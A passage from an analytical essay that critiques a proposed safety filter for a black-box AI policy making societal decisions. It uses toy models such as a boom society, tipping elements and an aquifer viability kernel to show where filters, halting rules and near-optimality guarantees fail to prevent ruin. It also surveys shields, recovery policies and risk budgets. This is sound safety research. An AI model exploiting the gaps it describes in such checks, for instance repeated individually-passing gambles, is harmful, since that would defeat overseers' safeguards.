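The proof also bounds the error for each action separately, so each destructive action the black-box policy proposes is another chance for one to get through. A society that wants a total failure probability of 5 per cent over 100 decisions, with three actions each time, can set δ to 0.05/300. This increases the sampling term very little because δ appears only inside a logarithm. With H = 60 and C = 1 million, the increase is about 0.3 per cent.

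### When no action passes

Sometimes the filter leaves the black-box policy with no actions to choose from. Berdoz and Wattenhofer say that the policy then "stops operating", and that the society is guaranteed, with high probability, not to be in a destructive state at that point. They do not prove this. Presumably they reason that the filter checked the previous action and would have blocked it if it led to a destructive state.

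That reasoning fails because the filter checked only an average. The action with a 10 per cent chance of leading to a destructive state with a V* of 2 passes easily. There is also no previous check if the society was already in a destructive state when the machine took over.

A halt is evidence that the state is destructive. If the best attainable welfare is below 10, every action has a Q* below 10, but the filter requires an estimate of at least 10.5 + α. The required estimate is also out of reach in destructive states under every other permitted threshold, since γω + U_max is never smaller than ω. So unless its samples are misleading, the filter always halts in a destructive state, while in other states it halts only some of the time. Suppose the last action had a 10 per cent chance of leading to a destructive state, and the filter halts in 5 per cent of non-destructive states. Out of 100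 such actions, about 10 would lead to halts in destructive states and 4.5 to halts in others, so after a halt the probability that the society is in a destructive state is about 69 per cent.

The machine can halt in an acceptable state for several reasons. The margin may be too large for any action to pass. The black box may give zero probability to every action that would pass, so a policy that always proposes the same dangerous action can stop the machine even when good options exist. Finally, no safe action may exist. Suppose V* is 10.2, and the only available action leads to a state with welfare 0.9. The expected V* after that action is (10.2 − 0.9)/0.95, or about 9.8, so the action is unsafe even though the present state is not destructive.

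The methods that Krasowski and colleagues survey rule out this last situation by counting an action as safe only if every state it could lead to is acceptable and offers at least one further safe action. By induction, a system that starts in a safe state always has a safe action available until the task ends. To apply this definition, designers need a model that covers everything that could happen, including the worst disturbances. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's condition has no such recursive requirement, so a series of safe actions can lead to a state with no safe action.

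Halting also has consequences. The economy keeps running when a government stops setting budgets, and the filter has not checked what happens next. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers commonly count "taking no action" as one of the available actions. If the society does the same, a halt means that doing nothing either failed the check along with every other action or was an action the black box would never have chosen. Suppose that in a banking crisis a rescue has a Q* of 9, letting the banks fail has a Q* of 3, and the filter blocks both. If the banks fail when the machine stops, halting brings about the worse outcome.

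### Alternatives to halting

Other filters specify what to do in this situation. Pranger and Könighofer call a state "dangerous" when no action meets the risk limit, whereas Berdoz and Wattenhofer treat the same situation as reassuring. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then allows only the least risky actions. The shield in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) switches to a default policy that the designer chooses in advance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes recovery policies, which learn to take over when the main policy is likely to enter an unsafe state. It recommends them when danger is easier to recognise than the best course of action.

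Some of these ideas would be easy to add to the filter for social decisions. The planner has already estimated Q* for every action, so when none passes, the machine could take the one with the highest estimate. In the banking crisis, that would probably be the rescue. For that one decision, the machine would act as the planner from the previous section, without the accuracy that near-optimality requires. The society could also hand the decision to a parliament, much as Krasowski and colleagues suggest that human feedback could supply a replacement action. This would work only if people could decide quickly enough and still had the knowledge to do so.

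Under the formal definition, however, taking the least bad action can make a policy unsafe, because the policy then has some chance of taking an action that violates the inequality. A policy that halts takes no action that could violate it, so it counts as safe even if the rescue would have left the society much better off.

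## Whether either requirement implies the other

Berdoz and Wattenhofer call safety "considerably weaker" than near-optimality because a safe policy need not come close to the best attainable welfare. Such a policy can be almost as far from optimal as possible. But safety is not weaker in the logical sense, because that would require every near-optimal policy to be safe, and a near-optimal policy can be unsafe.

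Near-optimality is measured relative to V*(s), which drops when the society's prospects drop, while safety requires those prospects to meet a fixed threshold ω.

### A ruined society

If a society's welfare will be zero forever, whatever anyone does, every policy is optimal. But no action is safe for any ω above zero, because welfare will also be zero from the next state onward.

Strictly speaking, this already shows that near-optimality does not imply safety. The definition of a safe policy covers every current state, so if even one state is ruined, the optimal policy fails the definition there. But that would be an odd objection to the policy, because no policy could have helped. The more important question is whether a near-optimal policy can ruin a society that is doing well.

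An agent can be optimal, under some definitions, and still end up in a destructive state. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, study agents that must learn how their environment works. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if its shortfall from the best attainable value shrinks to zero over time, measured from wherever its own actions have taken it. They note that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" then counts as optimal, because no other policy could do better from there. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, makes the same point about traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that the strongest version of this optimality drives an agent to try everything, including its own destruction, unless that becomes impossible.

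Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition also applies in the state before a society enters a trap, so a near-optimal policy cannot enter one that would reduce social welfare by more than ε. This gives less protection to a society that has less welfare to lose.

### When a near-optimal action is also safe

Suppose a deterministic policy takes action a in state s. Its long-run welfare from s cannot exceed Q*(s,a), because Q* assumes the best possible decisions after a. So if the policy is within ε of the optimum,

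V*(s) − ε ≤ Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V*(s′)]

where E stands for the expected value. Since r(s,a), the expected welfare of the next state, is at most U_max, rearranging gives

E[V*(s′)] ≥ (V*(s) − ε − U_max) / γ

The right-hand side is at least ω, and the action is therefore safe, whenever

V*(s) ≥ γω + U_max + ε

If near-optimality holds in that state with probability at least 1 − δ, then the action is also safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The formula looks like the action filter's threshold with ε in place of α because both come from replacing the unknown r(s,a) with its largest possible value.

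In the running example, with ω = 10 and ε = 2, the bound is 9.5 + 1 + 2 = 12.5. A society that could still reach a long-run welfare of 12.5 is safe for one more step under any deterministic near-optimal policy. If the best attainable welfare is below 9.5, no action is safe, because even with zero welfare in the next state, the best attainable welfare from then on would be less than 9.5/0.95 = 10. Between 9.5 and 12.5, safety depends on the details of the society.

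The sparse-sampling planner does somewhat better than the general bound. To keep its total loss below 2, it has to keep the loss from each decision below about 0.1, as long as its samples are not misleading. Replacing ε with 0.1 lowers the bound to 10.6.

This guarantee covers only one step. A near-optimal action in a state with a V* of 12.5 may lead to a state with a V* of 10, where the bound no longer applies. Assuming that every state meets the bound would not help, because there would then be no destructive states and every policy would be safe, however bad.

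The proof also requires the policy to be deterministic. Near-optimality concerns a policy's average result, so a random policy can be near-optimal even if it occasionally takes a terrible action. For example, in a perfect society with a V* of 20, a policy might preserve the society except for a 0.5 per cent chance at each step of taking an action that makes welfare zero forever. Its long-run welfare is about 18.2, which is within 2 of the optimum. It is also near-optimal after the ruin, because welfare is then zero under every policy. But it has a 39 per cent chance of ruining the society within 100 steps, and it is unsafe because a safe policy never takes an unsafe action, even rarely.

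### The idle society

A much simpler example shows that safety does not imply near-optimality. At each step, a machine chooses between working, which gives a welfare of 0.9, and idling, which gives 0.1. It can always switch, so the best attainable welfare is 0.9/0.05 = 18 in every state, and every action is safe for any ω up to 18. A machine that idles forever is therefore safe, but it achieves only 0.1/0.05 = 2, so it is near-optimal only if the tolerance is at least 16.

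Idling for one step and then working forever would give 0.1 + 0.95 × 18 = 17.2, so each idle step loses only 0.8. Near-optimality depends on the discounted sum of these losses, which is 0.8/0.05 = 16 if the idling never stops. The safety condition requires only that a good future still be available at each step, and one always is.

No choice of the threshold ω guarantees that a safe policy is near-optimal when the tolerance is below the full range of long-run welfare. For example, if work gave a welfare of 1 and idleness gave 0, permanent idleness would be safe even at ω = 20, the highest possible threshold, but its long-run welfare would be 0.

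### The boom society

In a boom society, the machine can keep welfare at 0.6 forever, which is worth 12. It can also start a boom that nobody can stop. Welfare is then 1 for 18 steps and zero forever after. The boom is worth

20 × (1 − 0.95^18) ≈ 12.06

so the optimal policy starts it immediately. Any deterministic policy with a tolerance of 0.05 has to start it as well, because the steady life falls 0.056 short. With ε = 2, near-optimality allows either choice.

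One might expect safety to prevent this, and at ω = 10 it does not. After the first step of the boom, 17 good steps remain, which are worth 11.64. That is more than 10, so the step is safe. Here is how the values continue:

| Boom step | Best attainable welfare after it | Safe at ω = 10? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.64 | yes |
| 2 | 11.20 | yes |
| 3 | 10.73 | yes |
| 4 | 10.25 | yes |
| 5 | 9.73 | no |
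| 10 | 6.73 | no |
| 18 | 0 | no |

The first unsafe step is the fifth, and by then the society has no alternative. The first decision determines this outcome, even though it passes comfortably.

The bound from the proof fits these numbers exactly. An optimal policy has ε = 0, so the bound is 10.5. The society's V* is above the bound before each of the first four steps and below it, at 10.25, before the fifth. Under an optimal policy, the gap between V* and its maximum of 20 can grow by at most about 5 per cent per step, and a boom at full welfare makes it grow at that maximum rate.

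An action filter would not save this society either. With ω = 10 and α = 1, the filter allows only actions whose estimated value is at least 11.5. The boom has a Q* of 12.06 and one more steady step has a Q* of 12.05, so with accurate estimates both pass. After two steps of the boom, the filter blocks the third because its Q* is only 11.20, and the machine halts. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's assurance that a halted society is not in a destructive state is technically correct here, since V* is still 11.20, but the society is ruined afterwards.

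A higher threshold, such as ω = 11.8, would make the boom unsafe under the definition, because its first step would fail while the steady life would pass. But the filter compares every action in a state with the same number, so if its estimates are accurate, it can't block the best action and allow a worse one. No ω would therefore make it block the boom and allow the steady life. The alternative filter suggested earlier, which compares only the estimated future welfare with the threshold, could do so if its margin were below about 0.16. Counting every state in which collapse is unavoidable as destructive would be more direct.

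Someone who accepts the welfare measure could reply that the boom is slightly better by that measure, and that calling it ruin brings in a value the measure leaves out. I think this is right, but it is also a reason to distrust the measure. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 0.951 makes the steady life worth more than the boom. It seems unwise to let a society's survival depend on so small a change in a number that nobody knows how to set.

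### Ruin as the best plan in economics

Economists have long known that the best plan can be to use a resource up. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considers the sole owner of a fishery who wants to maximize discounted profit. The fish have a minimum viable population, below which deaths exceed births. Cropper proves that if the stock starts close enough to this minimum, the owner does best to fish it to extinction, provided that some fishing is still profitable once the stock is below the minimum. This can hold even with a low discount rate, and even if the cost of catching another fish becomes infinite as the stock approaches zero.

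The reason is that a stock just above the minimum grows very slowly. If its surplus over the minimum grows at a continuous rate of at most 10 per cent a year, a surplus of one tonne needs at least 46 years to become 100 tonnes, even without fishing. With γ = 0.95, profits 46 years away count for only about 9 per cent of their value. As the starting stock approaches the minimum, the value of fishing sustainably goes to zero, but the value of taking everything now does not.

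Cropper also considers a species with no minimum viable population. Driving it extinct can then be the best plan if the discount rate is higher than the species' maximum growth rate, but again only if the starting stock is small. If the stock is large, the owner may do better to keep the fishery going, even at a high discount rate. This resembles the bound on V*(s), because a society with good prospects has more to lose, so an optimal policy is less likely to put those prospects at risk.

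Ruin can be optimal even without discounting. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year and brings a 1 per cent risk of human extinction for each year of use. All the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors keep the higher income forever. The discount rate then cancels out because it scales the gains and losses equally.

This leaves a comparison between growth and the value of life. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six years of average consumption. The best plan is to keep using the AI until that figure rises to ten, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. If utility grows with the logarithm of consumption, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises by a factor of 55 and humanity runs a one-in-three risk of extinction. If people are more averse to risk, with a coefficient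 of 2 instead of 1, the value of life rises much faster with income, so the best plan is to stop after 4.5 years, with a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the best plan in both cases is not to start using the AI.

Jones says that these risk figures are made up, so they are no guide to policy, but they show how easily an optimum can switch between accepting a large risk of extinction and accepting none. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's safety condition would not reliably rule out the gamble. In the logarithmic case, utility is 6 today, 10 after a success and 0 after extinction. The average after the gamble is 0.67 × 10 = 6.7, so a society that set its threshold at today's level of welfare would count a one-in-three chance of extinction as safe.

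### Making ruin unattractive

Changing the objective can make near-optimality imply the avoidance of ruin. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) works out when this succeeds for controllers of machines such as robots. It uses the viability kernel, the set of states from which some course of action avoids failure forever. An optimal controller never leaves the kernel if leaving is always worth less than staying. The paper proves that a large enough penalty for failure ensures this, and that a finite penalty is always enough if there is a limit on how long failure can take once it is unavoidable. A larger penalty than necessary does no harm in theory, since a controller that never fails never incurs it.

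The necessary penalty grows exponentially with the time until the failure, because it has to make up for the discounting between the decision and the ruin. In the boom society, a one-off penalty of 0.14 on reaching the ruined state is enough to make the steady life optimal. To rule out the boom for every deterministic policy within 2 of the optimum, the penalty has to exceed about 5.2. If the boom lasted 45 steps, making the steady life optimal would require a penalty of about 60, and if it lasted 100 steps, about 1,330.

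Such numbers do not fit Berdoz and Wattenhofer's framework, where utilities have fixed bounds and nobody can report −60. A designer who adds a penalty is therefore adding their own judgement of how bad ruin is to what the citizens report. That may well be justified, but the policy would then be near-optimal for a different objective from the society's measured welfare.

Massiani and colleagues also show that penalties work badly when the designer is willing to accept some risk. In their example, the best policy within the permitted risk takes the dangerous action 10 per cent of the time, but no penalty singles out that policy. If the penalty is low, the optimal controller always takes the dangerous action, and if the penalty is high, it never does. At the break-even point, every frequency from 0 to 100 per cent is equally good. This is a serious limitation for a society because few important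 decisions are free of risk.

### Optimal, sustainable and safe policies in a tipping model

The boom and idle societies are extreme cases, so they don't show how often the requirements conflict. *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) examines this in a model small enough to solve completely. A tipping element is a part of a system, such as an ice sheet or a fish stock, that can shift abruptly into a different condition.

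Their environment has two states, prosperous and degraded. In the prosperous state, low pressure on the environment gives a modest reward with no risk of collapse. High pressure normally gives a larger reward, but with probability c the environment collapses into the degraded state and there is no reward. The degraded state gives no reward, and the environment recovers from it with probability ρ at each step, but only under low pressure.

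Barfuss and colleagues compare two policies. The cautious policy always applies low pressure. The risky policy applies high pressure while the environment is prosperous and low pressure after a collapse. They express values as a weighted average reward per step, so multiplying by 20 converts them to the scale of long-run welfare in the running example. If the high reward is 1, the cautious policy's value in the prosperous state is simply the low reward. The risky policy's values are

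prosperous: (1 − c)(1 − (1 − ρ)γ) / (1 − (1 − c − ρ)γ)

degraded: (1 − c)ργ / (1 − (1 − c − ρ)γ)

They then judge each policy in three ways:

- **Optimal:** no other policy has a higher value in any state.
- **Sustainable:** in every state that the society eventually visits under the policy, the policy's value is at least a minimum acceptable level.
- **Safe:** the society eventually visits only the prosperous state.

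All eight combinations of these properties occur. Five settings are enough to produce them, with γ = 0.95, a recovery probability of 20 per cent and a low reward of 0.5. The table lists the properties that each policy has:

| Collapse probability | Minimum acceptable value | Cautious policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | sustainable, safe | optimal, sustainable |
| 10% | 0.7 | safe | optimal |
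| 20% | 0.3 | optimal, sustainable, safe | sustainable |
| 30% | 0.3 | optimal, sustainable, safe | none |
| 30% | 0.7 | optimal, safe | none |

At a collapse probability of 10 per cent, for example, the risky policy is worth 0.64 in the prosperous state and 0.51 in the degraded one. Both values exceed the cautious policy's 0.5, and even a society that has just collapsed expects enough future welfare to consider its situation acceptable. If the minimum is 0.7, neither policy is sustainable, and a society that wants to be safe must accept less than it considers acceptable.

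Barfuss and colleagues varied all five of the model's parameters evenly between 0 and 1 to see how common each combination of criteria is. In about 45 per cent of cases, the policy met all three criteria or none. The most common disagreement was a risky policy that was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. These results are shares of a parameter space, which are weak evidence of how often real decisions involve a conflict. For instance, half of the sampled discount factors are below 0.5, which would be extremely short-sighted if each step is a year.

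Even when the society stops discounting (γ = 1), the optimal policy in this model can lead to repeated collapses. With a collapse probability of 10 per cent, the risky policy averages 0.6 per step, compared with 0.5 for the cautious policy, because the society recovers from each collapse. If recovery is impossible, the risky policy's average falls to zero and the cautious policy is better.

### Climate, fisheries and farming

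Barfuss and colleagues place three real systems in the model by estimating how long each takes to collapse and to recover. They intend this as a qualitative illustration. It is crude because it treats the whole climate as a single tipping element.

Farming gives the clearest result. They assume that intensive use degrades land in about 100 years, as in the wheat belt of Western Australia, and that the soil takes about 300 years to recover. The optimal policy is then very likely the risky one, which is neither sustainable nor safe. For fisheries, they assume a collapse after 20 years, roughly as long as the Baltic cod stock stayed high before its decline, and a recovery over 50 years. The result then depends too much on the other parameters to favour either policy. They add that fishers cannot wait decades for the fish to return and would have to leave the trade.

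For the climate, they assume almost no chance of recovery and a collapse within 30 to 50 years if emissions continue as usual. All three criteria favour caution if collapse would come within about 20 years, but the risky policy is likely to be optimal if it would take 50 years or more, so the climate is near the boundary. In their formulas, this boundary depends strongly on the discount factor γ. When low emissions give half the reward of high ones and recovery is impossible, the risky policy becomes optimal at collapse times above 20 years if γ is 0.95, but only above 100 years if γ is 0.99.

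Barfuss and colleagues' definition of "safe" requires a society to stay in the favourable state. This is stricter than Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition, which requires only that the society could still do well enough from wherever it ends up. With a collapse probability of 10 per cent and a recovery probability of 20 per cent, the best attainable welfare after a collapse is 0.51 × 20, or about 10.2. This is above ω = 10, so the degraded state is not destructive, and high pressure is a safe action by Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition.

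Their definition is closer to what Barfuss and colleagues call sustainable. If a policy's own value is acceptable in every state it ends up visiting, the best attainable welfare in those states must be acceptable too, so its actions there are safe for the corresponding ω. The reverse is false because, in the idle society, a good future is always attainable but the policy never reaches it.

In the climate case, gambles that are each safe by Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition again add up to a high risk of ruin. With γ = 0.95, a collapse time of 50 years and no possibility of recovery, the best attainable welfare before a collapse is about 14.3, which the society gets by continuing to emit. After one more year of high emissions, its expected value is still 14.0, well above the threshold of 10. Unlike in the boom society, where the values fell as the end approached, these values stay the same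 every year until the collapse. High emissions therefore pass the test each time, even though they carry a 63 per cent chance of permanent collapse within 50 years.

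## Which states should count as destructive

Some stricter definitions of safety would rule out the high emissions in the climate example, but they also have drawbacks. The definitions differ on three difficult cases: a gamble that a society keeps repeating, a slow decline that nobody can halt, and a recovery that is possible but that nobody knows how to achieve.

### A gamble taken again and again

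Suppose an action has a 10 per cent chance of ruining a society, which then has zero welfare forever. Otherwise it leads to a state whose best attainable welfare is 20. The expected value is 18, so the action is safe at ω = 15. But a policy that takes this action 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of ruining the society. If the policy keeps taking the action forever, its long-run welfare is only about 6.2, even if welfare is perfect until the society is ruined.

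The condition also lets a society take a bigger risk of ruin when it has more to lose. If a society can attain v as long as it escapes ruin, the condition permits a probability of ruin of up to 1 − ω/v. At ω = 15, this is 25 per cent for v = 20 but only about 6 per cent for v = 16. Raising ω is a clumsy remedy. To limit the risk to 1 per cent at v = 20, ω would have to be 19.8, and a society that could never do better than 19 would then have no safe actions.

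*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot with a similar choice. The robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one for every step of travel. The direct route takes 10 steps and passes through a crowd, with a 1 per cent risk per trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

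The mistake is to average over one trip at a time. Over 23 or more trips, the safe route also has the higher expected total, because a destroyed robot earns nothing on later trips. One could therefore still use expected welfare, but calculate it over everything the policy will do, and require the policy's own long-run welfare to stay above ω. The sustainability criterion of Barfuss and colleagues works this way, and the repeated gamble fails it. But checking this criterion requires a prediction of the policy's future choices, which nobody has for a black box.

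Baumann and colleagues also give an example where the expected total is misleading. A player stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50 per cent on heads and losing 40 per cent on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5 per cent per toss, but typical wealth shrinks by about 5 per cent, because a few enormous winners pull up the average. This problem does not arise in the running example, because welfare there stays between 0 and 1 and enormous gains are impossible.

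Other rules limit the danger more directly:

- A probability limit requires that, for each action, V*(s′) falls below ω with a probability of at most p.
- A limit on the worst outcomes requires that V*(s′), averaged over the worst fraction β of outcomes, is at least ω. In finance, this average is known as conditional value at risk.
- A risk budget requires that the society enters a destructive state at any time during the whole period with a probability of at most, say, 5 per cent.

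With p = 5 per cent, the probability limit blocks the gamble. Its weakness is that it treats a V* of 14.9 the same as a V* of zero. Averaging the worst outcomes takes their severity into account. With β = 20 per cent, half of the worst fifth is ruin and half is worth 20, so the average is 10 and the gamble fails. If the bad outcome were worth 12 instead of zero, the average would be 16 and the gamble would pass, while the probability limit would still block it. However, the result depends heavily on β. The original gamble passes when β is 40 per cent or more, and at 100 per cent the rule is the same as Berdoz and Wattenhofer's.

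Neither rule limits the risk that accumulates when an action is repeated. An action with a 1 per cent risk of ruin passes both, but a society that takes it 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of ruin. Only the budget prevents this. A budget of 5 per cent over 20 decisions allows 0.25 per cent for each. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) proves a similar result for machine controllers. If the risks permitted at each step add up to ε, the probability of any violation over the whole period is at most ε.

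A society has no fixed last decision, so the permitted risks have to shrink over time to keep their sum finite. Goodall suggests making each risk inversely proportional to the square of the decision's number. If the risks add up to 5 per cent, the first decision may carry a risk of about 3 per cent and the hundredth only about 0.0003 per cent. This leaves later generations almost no risk to take, which seems hard to justify to them.

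A budget can also be impossible to meet. If the most careful policy carries a 0.1 per cent risk of ruin per year, its risk over a century is about 9.5 per cent, so no policy can meet a budget of 5 per cent. The budget would then have to cover only the risk a policy adds beyond that of the most careful one.

A designer also cannot enforce a risk budget with a fixed list of forbidden actions. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) construct an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state. The policies differ in how often they visit the dangerous part of the system. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety is a property of policies, not of states or actions. An action filter could still enforce a budget if it tracked the risk already taken and included it in the state.

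### The slow decline

A state can be acceptable now even though every possible course of action eventually leads below the threshold. The boom society was in such a state from its first step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls these states "irrecoverable" and gives the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and moving too fast to stop. Research on medical treatment usually calls them dead ends.

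Thomas and colleagues assume that harm follows within a limited number of steps once a state is irrecoverable. For the car, this limit is the time it needs to stop, so a planner that looks that far ahead can avoid the danger. They looked ten steps ahead in their experiments with simulated walking robots. Nobody knows the limit for a society. A planner that looks 50 years ahead would miss soil degradation that takes a century.

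The viability kernel is the set of states from which a system can stay acceptable forever, so its definition has no time horizon. The concept comes from the work of the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) applies it to the joint management of the economy and the environment.

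One finds the kernel by working backwards:

1. List all the acceptable states.
2. Remove every state from which no action leads to a state still on the list.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing more drops out.

In an invented example, a region pumps either 2 or 3 units of water a year from an aquifer that holds up to 6 units. The aquifer refills by 2 units a year when it is fairly full, by less when it is low, and not at all when it is nearly empty. Every level except empty is acceptable.

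| Level | Yearly refill | Next level after pumping 2 | Next level after pumping 3 | Drops out in round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | never |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | never |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | never |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | empty | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | empty | empty | 1 |

The kernel consists of levels 4 to 6. At level 3 the region still has plenty of water, but it can no longer avoid losing the aquifer. The mistake was pumping 3 units at level 4.

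The kernel would likewise exclude every state of the boom society once the boom has begun, however long the boom lasts.

The kernel depends on which states go on the first list. Suppose the list contains the states with a current welfare of at least 0.5. A society that can stay in those states forever has a V* of at least 10, so this kernel is stricter than the threshold ω = 10. It is too strict in that it rules out even a temporary drop below 0.5. A society that must spend one year at 0.4 before staying at 0.9 forever would fail, even though its V* is 17.5.

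The alternative is to begin with all states whose V* is at least ω. The temporary sacrifice is then acceptable, but the declining aquifer is still removed because its V* must eventually fall below ω. This seems the most natural repair of Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition. Like the definition that Krasowski and colleagues describe, it ensures that every safe action leaves another safe action available.

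When outcomes are random, an action counts as leading to a state on the list only if every possible next state is on it. This rule excludes the 10 per cent gamble, but it also excludes any action with a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin, so the kernel of a real society would probably be empty. Moldovan and Abbeel reject certainty as a standard because some unlucky sequence of events can break almost any physical system. In practice, the kernel has to be combined with a probability limit or a risk budget.

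Computing the viability kernel also takes a lot of processing. The standard method, the Saint-Pierre algorithm, divides the state space into a grid and applies the backward procedure to the grid points. Three variables with 100 levels each give a million points, and ten give 10²⁰. According to Kittel and colleagues, the result generally includes some points outside the true kernel, although their share falls as the grid becomes finer. A safety test based on this result can therefore classify some unsafe states as safe.

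### Shelters, glades and lakes

Some states in the kernel are safer than others. In *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) classify these states by how much management they need. They imagine humanity in a boat on a river that runs through sunny and dark country. The boat drifts with the current unless people row, and the aim is to stay in the sun.

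| Region | Can the society stay acceptable forever? | Can it reach a shelter? |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | yes, without any management | it is already in one |
| Glade | yes, with management until it reaches a shelter | yes, through acceptable states only |
| Lake | yes, but only with permanent management | yes, but only through unacceptable states |
| Backwater | yes, but only with permanent management | no |
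| Trench | no, and it can never become acceptable again | no |

The first four regions together make up the viability kernel. Outside it, there are some states from which a society can recover permanently, and others where it moves in and out of the acceptable region forever. Heitzig and colleagues suggest a "machine world" as a possible backwater, in which people control nature down to the smallest detail. They can keep this up indefinitely, but the ecosystem has changed too much to sustain itself again.

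This matters for a machine that may halt, because the society drifts when the action filter blocks every action and nobody else takes over. This drift is harmless only in a shelter. A society that starts in a glade, a lake or a backwater eventually drifts out of the acceptable states.

Kittel and colleagues apply the classification to a small model of the world economy with three variables: carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. A state is acceptable if carbon dioxide stays below about 450 parts per million and yearly output stays above 40 trillion dollars, its level in 2000. Society can intervene by halving the basic rate of economic growth or by halving the cost of renewable energy relative to fossil fuels.

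They find that the world of about 2015 lies in a lake. With low growth, humanity can respect both limits forever, but the economy remains dependent on fossil fuels and growth must always be kept low. With the energy policy, humanity reaches a shelter in which renewables are so cheap that no further intervention is necessary, but it exceeds the carbon limit on the way. No combination of the two policies avoids this choice. The lake is also "time-limited", meaning society cannot put the decision off forever.

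The finding is a demonstration rather than a forecast, because the model has no proper carbon cycle and its authors call their figure for how fast knowledge of renewables goes out of date a very coarse guess. The dilemma is still instructive. A kernel built from acceptable present conditions rules out the crossing to the shelter, while one built from V* allows it if the future after the crossing is good enough. Heitzig and colleagues argue that people may have to settle such questions before they optimise anything.

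### The missing rescuer

A path to recovery counts towards V* even if nobody can find it. Suppose a society can recover from a crisis only by getting ten yes-or-no decisions right in a row. Welfare is zero until the last decision and perfect afterwards, and a single mistake rules out recovery permanently. The best attainable welfare is 12.6, so the state is not destructive at ω = 10. But a society that has to guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of recovering, so its expected long-run welfare is about 0.01.

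Viability kernels have the same weakness, because they too require only that some course of action exists.

The problem can arise even with only two options. Moldovan and Abbeel describe an explorer who can enter a place from which the way back leads either up or left. The explorer is certain that a way back exists but thinks the two directions equally likely. Similarly, a society in crisis might have two possible reforms, one that would restore a long-run welfare of 16 and one that would bring permanent ruin. If nothing indicates which is which, V* is 16, but the society can expect a welfare of at most 8 from choosing.

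Moldovan and Abbeel therefore call an outbound policy safe if a single return policy would bring the system back to its home state with at least a chosen probability when someone ends the exploration at a random time. The return policy must be the same in all the worlds the explorer considers possible, and the probability is averaged over those worlds.

They also show that an average of the possible worlds is not a substitute. Suppose a rescue measure works either every time or never, and both are equally likely. In the averaged model each attempt has a 50 per cent chance, so at least one of ten attempts looks almost certain to succeed, although the real chance is still 50 per cent. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's planner draws its samples from a single world model and could make this mistake. If someone estimated the model's error correctly, their margin α would prevent any harm, but it would do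 so by rejecting every action, because the KL divergence here is ln 2, which makes α about 470.

The requirement is hard to check. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always works. They instead use a stricter condition that is easy to compute. Their method first finds a good return policy, then finds the best exploration that keeps this return likely enough. In tests that included simulated Martian terrain, it explored better than standard methods, which tend to get stuck.

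Goodall goes further and ties safety to a backup policy, which the designer supplies along with a set of states in which it can keep the system forever. Before each step, a shield predicts what would happen if the main policy took its proposed action once and the backup then took over for a fixed number of steps. The main policy may act only if the system is predicted to stay within safe limits throughout and end up in the backup's set, with a probability of at least 1 minus the risk permitted for that step. Otherwise, the backup acts immediately.

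The shield predicts the future with a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. In ten simulated control tasks, the shielded system had no safety violations at the end of training, although some occurred earlier, before the model was accurate. In seven tasks, it earned the highest average reward of the methods without safety violations.

In the tenth task, the system had to make a one-legged robot hop forward without falling over. The shield intervened at every step, so the backup controlled the robot throughout instead of the learned policy. The robot got the full 1,000 points for staying upright but no credit for moving forward. Goodall concludes that performance depends critically on how good the backup is and on how large a set of states it can hold.

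For a society, the backup might be a caretaker government that renews last year's budget. Let V_b(s) be the long-run welfare if the caretaker takes over in state s. An action is then safe if the expected value of V_b(s′) is at least ω. This is stricter than the original condition, since V_b cannot exceed V*. In the running example, the alternative budget leads to a V* of 12, but if the caretaker could achieve only 9 from there, the filter would block that budget.

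In return, the filter no longer has to search for the best policy. Given an accurate world model, about 3,000 simulated futures are enough to estimate V_b to within 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence, however many actions are available. The machine can also follow the backup when no other action passes. The main difficulty is keeping the backup usable. After decades of rule by machine, there may be no officials left who know how to draw up a budget, so the world model's state would have to include officials' skills.

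### Preserving one goal or many

These welfare-based tests depend on the chosen measure of welfare. A policy can destroy something the measure leaves out and still count as safe. An alternative is to preserve the ability to pursue many different goals, in the hope that the right one is among them or at least resembles one of them.

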